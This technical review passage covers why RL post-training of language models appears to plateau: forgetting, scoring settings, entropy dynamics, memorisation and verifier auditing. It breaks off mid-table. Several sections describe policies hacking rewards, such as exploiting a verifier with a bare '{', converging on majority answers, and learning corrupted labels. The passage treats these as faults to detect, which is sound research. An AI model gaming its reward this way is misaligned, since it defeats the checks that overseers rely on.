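A policy can keep learning while its average stays flat if it forgets other problems just as fast, as happened in the *RLoop* experiments. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate the two effects. Attained gain is a problem's best success rate so far minus its initial rate, and unrecovered loss is the best rate minus the current one. Averaged over all problems,

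change in accuracy = attained gain − unrecovered loss

To test whether the order of training matters, researchers collected successful rollouts from RL runs and fine-tuned the starting model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, the original order gave a gain of 15.6 points and a loss of 7.9, for a net improvement of 7.7. Shuffling the same rollouts gave a gain of 14.0 and a loss of 3.6, for a net improvement of 10.4. The net improvement was therefore almost three points lower when the rollouts were kept in the order RL produced them. This was supervised training, and the size of the effect may differ in RL itself.

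In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text with RL. Validation accuracy flattened after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. They then put some mastered problems (those with all rollouts correct) back into the training batches, at about 2% of all prompts. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 64.1%, against 60.3% with plain GRPO. Even a 1% share avoided the plateau, so forgetting was probably part of the cause.

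Counting lost problems can exaggerate forgetting. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested eight checkpoints per run and found that, on average, up to 25% of a benchmark's questions were solved at some checkpoint but wrong at the end. With one sampled answer per checkpoint, a problem with a constant 50% success rate would show this pattern in about half of all runs, even without forgetting. Qin and colleagues found at least one wrong rollout in 269 of 1,275 reviews of mastered problems, or 21%. With eight rollouts per review, a constant success rate of 97% would produce about the same figure. It is better to estimate each problem's success rate from many answers, then confirm apparent losses with new answers.

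Forgetting can be absent from the training log if the program stops sampling problems that the policy has mastered. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trained a model on software tasks, reward on such retired tasks fell by about ten points between steps 350 and 500. The training average did not reflect this drop because it covered only the tasks still in use. Part of the drop came from rollouts that ended in an invalid format or hit a limit, each of which received a reward of −1. On one group of retired tasks, these rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. If a success earns 1, this increase accounts for at most about four of the ten points.

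### Scoring settings that hide improvement

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives each problem a single answer. Sampled decoding draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as training rollouts do. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 40% while one wrong answer remains more likely, sampled accuracy on that problem quadruples, but the greedy answer may still be wrong. The choice of evaluation mode can even reverse a result. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 16.7 points under greedy decoding but lost 23.6 points with its thinking mode switched on. Sampling at the training temperature is better for diagnosing a plateau because it measures the distribution that training changes.

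The evaluation settings have to be the same for every checkpoint. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature could shift scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.

Answer extraction can flatten a curve too. Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only in the required format, while lenient scoring accepts it wherever it appears. If a policy spends its early training learning the format, its strict score climbs quickly and then levels off once nearly every answer is in the right place, even if its math is still slowly improving. Lenient scoring avoids this, but a rule that takes the last number in the text may give credit for a number that was never meant as the answer. Plotting both scores shows which kind of improvement has stopped. (The training verifier can have the same extraction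 faults, but those need their own check.)

Output-length limits matter most when responses grow during training. Suppose accuracy on finished responses rises from 70% to 75%, while the share cut off before an answer rises from 2% to 8.5%. The overall score stays at 68.6%. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tightening the limit to 3,072 tokens lowered AMC scores from about 66% to 57% for the base model and from about 77% to 69% for the trained one. The share of truncated responses therefore belongs on the same plot as accuracy.

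Scores on a probe set can also level off because they are close to the highest score the set allows. If 20 of its 500 reference answers are wrong, a policy that solves every problem scores 96%, and one at 94% can gain two more points. Tu and colleagues note that some reported failures on harder reasoning tests came from token limits and unsolvable items. A quick way to find bad reference answers is to read the problems on which late checkpoints keep giving the same answer and being marked wrong. Contamination, where the base model has already seen the test problems, can put scores near the ceiling before training starts.

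Verma encountered several of these faults in one evaluation. A trained model looked broken with a 512-token limit and loose extraction, but with 2,048 tokens and strict extraction it scored 90.5% on grade-school math, against 89.5% for its base model. Each model was tested on 200 problems, so the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, and the test gives very little evidence about whether training had helped.

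### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Many schedules lower it along a cosine curve, where the rate after a fraction t of the run is ½(1 + cos πt) of its peak. If it falls to zero, the last quarter of the steps accounts for only about 2.5% of the run's total learning rate. Accuracy will then usually flatten near the end, even if the policy could still improve.

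Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report a plateau that they attribute to this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50. Their main aim was to track changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. Because separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, they trained a single dictionary on activations from all the checkpoints and kept it fixed, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout the run.

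The changes were small and gradual, and the largest were in the late layers. Features that strengthened were mostly active on arithmetic operators, step breaks and math delimiters, while those active on the people, objects and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The reward required a correct answer inside a tag or box. Du and colleagues scored each response strictly, by the same rule, and leniently, by looking for the answer in a box, then in a tag, then as the final number. They also recorded the tag rate, the share of responses with a valid tag or box, whether or not the answer was right. The strict score is roughly the lenient score times the tag rate.

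| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After 600 steps | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Before training, with strengthened features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, while lenient accuracy rose by 3.3 points, well within its error. Most of the measured gain therefore came from putting answers where the grader could find them. The last row comes from adding the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's activations, which reproduced the effect of training without changing any weights.

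They then restarted from the apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408, and the tag rate reached 0.983. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.300, strict accuracy would have been about 0.295 at that tag rate. So roughly 25 points of the 36-point rise in strict accuracy came from formatting and 11 from more correct answers.

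This is useful evidence that a flat curve need not mean a policy has reached its limit, but it is weaker than it looks. The published intervals imply about 120 test problems, which makes the gain in the lenient score about 1.8 unpaired standard errors. It is also unclear which checkpoint the restart used, because its starting row, with a strict score of 0.050 and a tag rate of 0.108, resembles the untrained model more than the 600-step one. Du and colleagues don't report a second continuation with a decaying learning rate, which would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the 2,000 extra steps. The result comes from one small model, so it can't show how often schedules cause plateaus, and a decaying schedule can't explain a plateau in a run whose learning rate is already constant.

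In another experiment, they examined where the newly correct answers came from. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong under greedy decoding and the trained model got right. They sampled the base model 64 times on each, and it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. On these problems, training had only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. However, the problems were easy, and a failure under greedy decoding is weak evidence that the base model couldn't solve a problem.

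Formatting doesn't account for all of the trained model's gain. In a separate comparison, adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt raised its score on the grade-school set from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. But on MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Du and colleagues also found features that arithmetic depended on. Removing them from a trained model cut lenient accuracy on the grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point.

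One heavily trained run appeared to collapse when its responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The policy had learned to output only the answer, inside its tag. It still wrote solutions of normal length on held-out problems, so anyone who looked only at the training rollouts would have misjudged the damage.

### A minimum standard for calling a plateau

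If a plateau is defined as a rise no larger than the measurement error, every run will count as one when the probe set is noisy enough. Anyone claiming a plateau should first choose the smallest gain that would matter, say two points, and then show that the data rule it out. A paired change of +0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6 has a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.7, which excludes a two-point gain. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from −2.4 to +3.4, which is too wide to tell whether the run has plateaued.

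A reasonable minimum is:

- The probe set has about 500 held-out problems with checked reference answers and visible room for improvement. Every checkpoint gets several sampled answers per problem under identical settings.
- The 95% interval for the paired change lies entirely below the smallest gain that matters. The stretch covers at least 100 steps, since Verma found that scores trailed other signs of learning by 50 to 100 steps (in his own runs, so the lag may differ elsewhere).
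- Lenient accuracy is flat as well as strict accuracy, and a rising truncation rate does not explain it.
- The learning rate stayed well above zero throughout the stretch.
- Per-problem success rates are available, so that a policy which has stopped learning can be told apart from one that is forgetting as fast as it learns.
- Any claim that the recipe plateaus, beyond this one run, rests on at least three training seeds.

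## Checking whether the training signal has run out

A plateau that remains after careful re-scoring may have a cause other than the verifier accepting wrong answers. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts, so a policy stops improving when those differences disappear. It can also stall because its rollouts have become too alike or too random, or because it has memorised the training problems. Numerical errors in the training code can limit a run's progress or ruin it even when the verifier is sound. Most of these problems show up in an ordinary training log.

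### Unanimous groups

Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts a single rollout for a given problem, and let G be the number of rollouts in a group. The rollouts are independent samples, so the verifier accepts all of them with probability s^G and rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a unanimous group, in which every rollout gets the same reward, is

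s^G + (1 − s)^G

At s = 0.95 and G = 8, the second term is negligible and the first gives the 66% mentioned earlier.

| Success rate s | Unanimous, G = 8 | Unanimous, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting the average reward into it can badly underestimate the share of unanimous groups. Suppose a policy solves half of its training problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Then 92% of groups are unanimous, but putting the average reward of 50% into the formula gives almost none. Because the curve is convex in s, the average reward always gives an underestimate unless every problem has the same success rate. Counting unanimous groups directly is better. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a suitable statistic, the fraction of prompts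 whose rewards vary within the group.

Mixed groups don't all contribute equally either. If one rollout in eight is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest available, but it is the only rollout with a positive advantage. If four are accepted, each gets +1, for a total of 4. In general, the positive advantages sum to G√(s(1 − s)), where s is now the share accepted in the group, and this sum is largest when half are accepted. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that, under its approximations, the gradient is also largest at a success rate of one half. Learning therefore slows well before every group becomes unanimous.

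Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, propose this explanation for early plateaus in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training reward rose quickly and then flattened, with 70–80% of the total gain coming before the plateau. The explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and show reward curves, not measurements of the variance within groups. Their advice to stop early also rests on training reward, which is weak evidence of held-out accuracy.

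### Dynamic sampling

The usual remedy is to leave unanimous groups out of updates. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this with dynamic sampling. As *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes it, DAPO generates the rollouts, discards unanimous groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. GRESO uses rewards from earlier passes through the data to predict which prompts will give unanimous groups, and skips those prompts before generating any rollouts.

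Refilling requires more generation as the policy improves. At s = 0.95 and G = 8, the program has to generate about three groups for each one it keeps, and at s = 0.99 about thirteen. Refilling doesn't help with problems that the policy never solves. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that a sampler can't create a gradient on a prompt with a success rate of zero and can only move effort to prompts that have a gradient.

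Dropping unanimous groups takes less compute than replacing them, and the loss is then averaged only over informative prompts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that this raised the level at which their fitted performance curve flattened, as did permanently removing any prompt once its pass rate reached 0.9. With their 16 rollouts per prompt, a problem with a pass rate of exactly 0.9 would still give a mix of correct and incorrect answers about 81% of the time, so removing it loses some signal in exchange for harder problems.

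Both methods change how to interpret the training logs. After dynamic sampling, every group in the batch contains both correct and incorrect answers, and the batch's average reward excludes problems that the policy always or never solves. The share of unanimous groups, whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, therefore has to come from the rollouts before filtering.

A high share of problems with no correct rollout is harder to interpret. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between this share and relative performance. But a policy that is weaker for any reason will fail more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that a missing training signal held it back.

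### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choice of next token is. If token i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of the policy's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. Logs usually report the average over all generated tokens. In entropy collapse, this average falls close to zero. The policy then gives nearly the same response every time it sees a problem, so each problem's success rate moves toward 0 or 1, and the responses in each group become all correct or all incorrect.

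Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why GRPO tends to reduce entropy. Reinforcing a response that is already probable concentrates the distribution further, while penalising one spreads it out. These effects don't cancel, even though GRPO's advantages average zero, because the policy is usually more confident in its accepted responses than in its rejected ones, and confidence makes the effect larger.

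To study this process on programming tasks, Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on example solutions for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs, then ran GRPO from each version. More supervised training raised pass@1 before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The best pass@10 that GRPO then reached fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. The versions had started with nearly equal pass@64, so they differed more in how they sampled solutions than in which problems they could solve.

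With eight rollouts per group, a success rate of 8.3% means that the rollouts are all correct or all wrong in half of all groups. In one run that started from the most heavily trained version, pass@1 was 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, every rollout would fail in at least 85% of groups. The missing signal can explain why this policy didn't recover, but it doesn't explain the initial fall from about 19% well, because many groups were still mixed at that rate and a missing gradient should leave a policy unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that optimiser momentum and weight decay caused further decline, but they did not test this separately.

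### Is entropy the cause of the plateau?

Experiments that control entropy directly provide the best evidence that a plateau can occur while the training problems still provide signal. Li and colleagues built Entrocraft, a filter that drops rollouts with positive advantages from the update when entropy is below a target range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 math samples. Between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, plain GRPO went from 75.2% to 76.6% on MATH-500 and from 9.9% to 9.4% on AIME 2025. With Entrocraft, the scores rose from 76.9% to 79.9% and from 13.1% to 16.2%. The training problems therefore still provided signal, since filtering the rollouts from the same dataset produced further gains.

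Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, got a similar result with a different method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed and accuracy rose sharply, then flattened at a lower level.

Even so, the entropy curve is a poor guide to accuracy. Across Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.09 on MATH-500 and −0.13 on AMC 2023. Li and colleagues' best schedule steadily lowered entropy from a target range of 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, and accuracy kept improving. A constant target became unstable after about 200,000 samples. If low entropy alone stopped learning, the falling schedule should have done worse. Their filter also changes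 which rollouts the policy learns from, so some of its benefit may come from that and not from entropy.

Preventing entropy collapse doesn't guarantee that accuracy will keep improving. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base using DAPO with Clip-Higher, a setting that loosens the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and erratic after step 100 while accuracy plateaued. This is entropy explosion, in which the policy's choices become so random that rewards carry little information about which choices were good.

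Wu and colleagues traced most of the growth to rollouts with negative advantages. They changed the baseline so that only accepted rollouts affect the update on hard problems, and only rejected ones do on easy problems. Accuracy then kept improving even though about 80% of rollouts had zero advantage. Training can therefore still have a useful signal when most advantages are zero, as long as the remaining rollouts are informative.

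An entropy explosion can also end in reward collapse. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) chose four combinations of model and dataset in which reward collapsed, and entropy rose sharply during each collapse. They estimated how much each token's update would change entropy, then blocked the updates that would raise it most, and all four runs stayed stable. When they also blocked the updates that would lower entropy most, all four collapsed earlier than the unmodified runs. The second filter removed more of the training signal, so the first filter's benefit can't come merely from training less. This is good evidence about collapsing runs, but the researchers selected settings that collapse, which is a different problem from a flat accuracy curve.

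These experiments support trying entropy control on a stalled run, but the entropy curve alone is not enough to diagnose the stall, because accuracy has risen while entropy fell and has stalled while entropy was high.

### What a fitted ceiling explains

Accuracy might also be flattening in the ordinary way, with each further gain costing more compute. Khatri and colleagues describe this with a saturating curve:

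R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is training compute, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B the steepness. Suppose a run starts at 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60 and B = 2. It reaches 0.45 at C_mid and 0.57 at three times C_mid. Doubling the compute from there adds only 2.2 points, so on a small probe set the run would appear to have stopped improving.

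Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source as the training data, with 16 responses to each. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. Three repeated runs of their recipe gave ceilings within about ±0.02 of each other.

However, the ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, using larger batches and allowing longer responses also raised it. Undoing one choice at a time in the final recipe usually changed A very little, so these gains do not simply add up. A fitted ceiling therefore estimates the performance that one recipe will approach with a particular model and dataset. It doesn't identify what limits that performance, which could be unanimous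 groups, numerical error or the base model.

Whether a run appears to plateau can also depend on the test set. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw benchmark scores stagnate while the pass rate on problems held out from the training set kept rising.

A ceiling is also hard to estimate before the curve starts to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two runs of Qwen3-14B-Base up to step 200 with both the saturating curve and a formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fits were almost perfect (R² above 0.99 on average) and often nearly indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the run trained on math alone stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the run trained on math and code levelled off. The data up to step 200 had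 not settled which run would do so. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses only the logarithmic formula because most of its runs ended before saturation.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a reward plateau from a model of GRPO's dynamics. The fitted constant can then be interpreted as the point where training settles, but that point still depends on the forces acting on the policy. For diagnosis, a saturating fit is most useful as a baseline. If a run falls clearly below a curve fitted to its own earlier progress, the shortfall needs further explanation, but a run that follows the curve may just be slowing down. A run that hacks the reward can also have a smooth curve with a high ceiling if the training verifier scores the held-out problems.

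### Saturation and memorisation

Rahman and colleagues studied what happens before and after training reward stops rising. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, math-specialised Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion, and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The tasks were math, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they sampled 16 answers per problem and kept only problems with 1 to 15 correct answers, so every problem could initially provide a training signal. The main training sets had 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 problems.

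Their saturation step is the first step at which training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run, and it has to come at least 50 steps before the end. The reward doesn't have to be near 1, so a run whose reward peaks at 0.40 saturates at 0.396. Because the definition depends on the highest reward of the whole run, nobody can be sure during training that saturation has occurred.

With eight math problems, the models behaved very differently:

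| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain before (points) | Further gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

(As the paper defines the last quantity, it is the best later score minus the score at saturation, which cannot be negative. The −1.9 must come from a slightly different calculation.)

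The Qwen models gained about as much from eight math problems as from 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 for meaningful generalisation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in reward suggests learning that transfers to new problems, and that fast saturation suggests memorisation. The contrast between Qwen and Llama fits this conclusion well, but the evidence within the Qwen family is mixed. The general model saturated earlier than the math-specialised one and gained less on AMC and a set of hard science problems, but it gained slightly more on MATH-500.

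Corrupting the labels gives more direct evidence of memorisation. The researchers replaced the reference answers to a fraction of the problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. At up to 30% corruption, most models performed about as well as with clean labels. On math and science, the Qwen models kept improving even at 70%. Llama got worse at 50% and above, yet its training reward on math was nearly the same at every level of corruption. It had learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, so its high reward was weak evidence that it could solve the problems.

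Rahman and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each response supported its answer with the necessary steps. On math, a much smaller share of correct responses passed for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's responses were more diverse, so lack of variety wasn't the reason for the fast saturation. In science and graph tasks, however, the share of supported answers didn't separate the models well. Only the diversity of the supported responses matched generalisation in all three domains, which is suggestive but rests on a handful of models.

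To test the link, they changed the model before RL. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. They first gave some versions further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of math text. Reasoning traces increased the share of supported answers, delayed saturation and improved generalisation. Traces plus extra pretraining worked best under every condition, including RL on eight problems and RL with 70% corrupted labels. Without the extra pretraining, traces gave only modest gains, and none with corrupted labels. The experiment shows that preparation before RL can prevent an early plateau. It doesn't establish that supported reasoning was the reason, because the traces also taught the model to write longer solutions and gave it more math to learn from.

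Rahman and colleagues advise that more RL is unlikely to help once reward has plateaued and held-out performance is flat. This advice is reasonable for their small datasets, where a policy that solves every training problem has nothing left to learn from. It is too strong as a general rule, because Li and colleagues got further gains on the same data by changing the update.

### Why memorisation looks like hacking

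A memorising run can have the same curves as a hacking run, but with clean labels its answers are correct, so a strong checker accepts them. The fault is that the policy learned little from them. More problems, or more varied ones, should help against memorisation but not against an exploit that works on any problem.

Memorisation and reward hacking overlap when the reference answers are wrong, because a policy that memorises a wrong label gets rewarded for an error. They also overlap when the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, because a remembered answer with unrelated steps is then a false positive.

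The training settings help show whether the model may have overfit. A model that hasn't finished its first pass through the data can't have memorised problems through repetition, unless the dataset contains duplicates. Reusing each batch of rollouts for more updates makes overfitting more likely. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to two and four, training reward rose, but average accuracy on math tests improved by less than 1% and pass@64 fell.

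### Objective-level hacking

A run can also go wrong in the step between a correct reward and the update. Most systems generate rollouts with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. The two hold the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Let

ρ = π_train / π_infer

be the ratio of those probabilities, which should be exactly 1. If X is a token's contribution to the training objective, averaging over tokens from the inference software gives

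E_infer[X] = E_train[X/ρ] = E_train[X] + Cov(X, 1/ρ)

The last step holds because 1/ρ averages 1 under the training probabilities. The covariance is an accidental extra term in the objective. Training can increase it by making numerical error correlate with advantage, which has nothing to do with solving problems. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this objective-level hacking in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*. Despite the name, it can happen with a perfect verifier.

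In an ordinary GRPO run on Qwen3-30B-A3B, mismatch, measured as the standard deviation of ρ across tokens, kept growing. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Correcting the objective for the difference in probabilities slowed the growth and improved validation scores, although it left the software unchanged.

To test causation, they started from a stable setup and deliberately gave the wrong amount of credit to tokens with a probability below 0.1. Multiplying these tokens' weight by only 1.2 made mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. As mismatch grew, performance declined irreversibly. Random changes in weight that averaged to zero had no such effect, so the mismatch grew because of consistent bias, not noise. It is less clear whether the mismatch then damaged performance or the bias caused both.

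The problem is much smaller in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Over the same range of steps, mismatch grew by 88% in the mixture-of-experts model and by 2% in a dense 7-billion-parameter model. Numerical error may still matter for plateaus in dense models, because Khatri and colleagues' precision fix, which was meant to reduce the same mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in a dense model.

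### What to read in the log

No single reading is decisive, but together they narrow the possibilities. Each should cover the plateau and the period before it.

| Possible cause | What the log would show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems too easy | Groups with every rollout accepted become common; reward near its maximum | Most groups are still mixed |
| Training problems too hard | Groups with every rollout rejected dominate; reward stays low | Rejected answers turn out to be correct |
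| Entropy collapse | Entropy near zero; both kinds of unanimous group increase | Accuracy was still rising at the same entropy |
| Entropy explosion | Entropy high and erratic; reward stalls or falls | Entropy is steady |
| Memorisation | Reward rises on repeated problems but not on problems seen for the first time | The run is still in its first epoch |
| Objective-level hacking | Mismatch between training and inference probabilities grows | Mismatch is small and constant |

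Verma recommends a similar combination when entropy collapses and then explodes: check entropy, the standard deviation of the reward, and response length together.

The first row of the table needs care because hacking can also produce unanimous groups. One of Rahman and colleagues' experiments used no reference answers and rewarded whichever answer was most common in the group. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Since identical answers always match the majority, the policy could earn full reward without solving anything. Its log would show low entropy, high reward and unanimous groups, much like the log of a policy that had mastered its training problems.

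An exploit that works every time against an ordinary math verifier would leave the same traces as problems that have become too easy. It would also be hard to undo, because once every rollout gets the same reward, GRPO has no gradient to remove it. A verifier that accepts almost everything causes the same loss of signal. Before concluding that the problems are too easy, one should therefore use a strong checker to rescore a random sample of groups in which every rollout was accepted. If the answers are correct, the natural next step is harder problems. If many are wrong, the signal has run out because the policy is hacking.

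## Checking what the verifier wrongly accepts and rejects

Re-scoring unanimous groups only catches an exploit that already works every time. To catch one that works some of the time, someone has to grade a random sample of accepted and rejected responses from early and late in the run. This is the most direct test for reward hacking because it measures the share of responses that exploit the verifier. It requires grading a few hundred responses per checkpoint and no new training.

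### Running the audit

1. Pick an early checkpoint, from before the plateau, and a late one from well inside it.
2. Sample one response from each checkpoint to the same 1,000 or so training problems, using the training prompt, temperature and length limit.
3. Run the training verifier in exactly the configuration that the run used. Note the acceptance rate p, and count crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.
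4. Draw 200 accepted and 200 rejected responses at random from each checkpoint.
5. Shuffle them and give them to the strong checker without the verifier's verdicts. The question here is whether the final answer is correct (grading the reasoning steps is a separate and harder job).
6. Work out the error rates and their intervals, then compare the checkpoints.

Saved rollouts can replace fresh ones if they were logged before unanimous groups were filtered out. They should still come from different problems, because verifier errors cluster within problems. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for a rule checker's failures within groups of eight rollouts, where 0 would mean independent failures and 1 identical ones. Shared problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation. At that level, 200 responses from 25 groups carry about as much information as 42 independent ones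 (200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

Let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that the strong checker marks wrong, and m the fraction of rejected responses that it marks correct. Then

true accuracy = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)m

false-positive rate = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

false-negative rate = (1 − p)m / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)m]

The false-positive rate is a fraction of all wrong responses, while the hacked share is a fraction of accepted ones, so the two can differ a lot.

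### An example with 10 errors early and 58 late

Suppose the acceptance rate rose from 60% at the early checkpoint to 80% at the late one. Suppose also that the strong checker finds 10 wrong answers among the 200 accepted responses from the early checkpoint and 58 among the 200 from the late one, and that it finds 30 correct answers among the rejected responses from the early checkpoint and 20 among those from the late one.

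| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked share q (95% interval) | 5% (2.7–9.0%) | 29% (23.2–35.6%) |
| Correct among rejected, m (95% interval) | 15% (10.7–20.6%) | 10% (6.6–14.9%) |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 56% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 3% |
| True accuracy | 63% | 59% |

These are Wilson intervals. For an observed share q̂ in a sample of n, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[q̂ + z²/2n ± z√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

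Wilson intervals are more reliable for error rates near zero than the usual interval of two standard errors each way. If the checker finds no errors in 200 responses, the usual interval has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%.

The hacked share rose by 24 points with a standard error of 3.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The fall in true accuracy is much less certain, because even if p is known exactly, the 4-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The audit is good for detecting a rise in accepted errors but too imprecise to measure small changes in accuracy, which are better measured with a probe set scored by the strong checker.

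A jump this large would probably show up in 50 responses per checkpoint. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 430 responses per checkpoint, and a rise from 1% to 3% requires about 760.

The mix of problems can also change q. A late checkpoint usually has responses accepted on harder problems, where wrong answers and faulty reference answers may be more common. Repeating the comparison on only the problems with an accepted response at both checkpoints shows whether the change in mix fully explains the rise in q.

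### Why the responses must come from the current policy

Published error rates for a verifier cannot replace the audit because, even if those rates stay fixed, the hacked share depends on how often the policy is right. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the hacked share is 3.6% on problems that the policy solves 60% of the time. It rises to 33% on problems that the policy solves 10% of the time, because there are many more wrong answers for the verifier to accept.

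The verifier's error rates also change during training, because training favors whatever the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues tested the verifier that their policy later hacked on a fixed set of responses to problems from DeepScaleR, the math dataset they trained on. Combined with rules, the verifier had a precision of 0.983, meaning that 1.7% of the responses it accepted were wrong. Those responses came from a different model that was trying to solve the problems, so the result could not be used to predict what would happen when a policy started answering with "{".

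In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that a reward model's accuracy on fixed test sets may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning, and that many reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems and formats. There is some direct evidence of drift in verifiers that work without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the fraction of wrong responses that such a verifier rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing them got stronger. The experiment did not involve training, and Gupta and Joshi treat the same drift in verifiers with a reference answer as a hypothesis.

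### What rule-based checkers get wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with GPT-4o's marks as the standard. On math, precision was between 0.99 and 1. Recall, the fraction of correct responses that the checker accepts, was lower:

| Dataset | Verl (mostly string matching) | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
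| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
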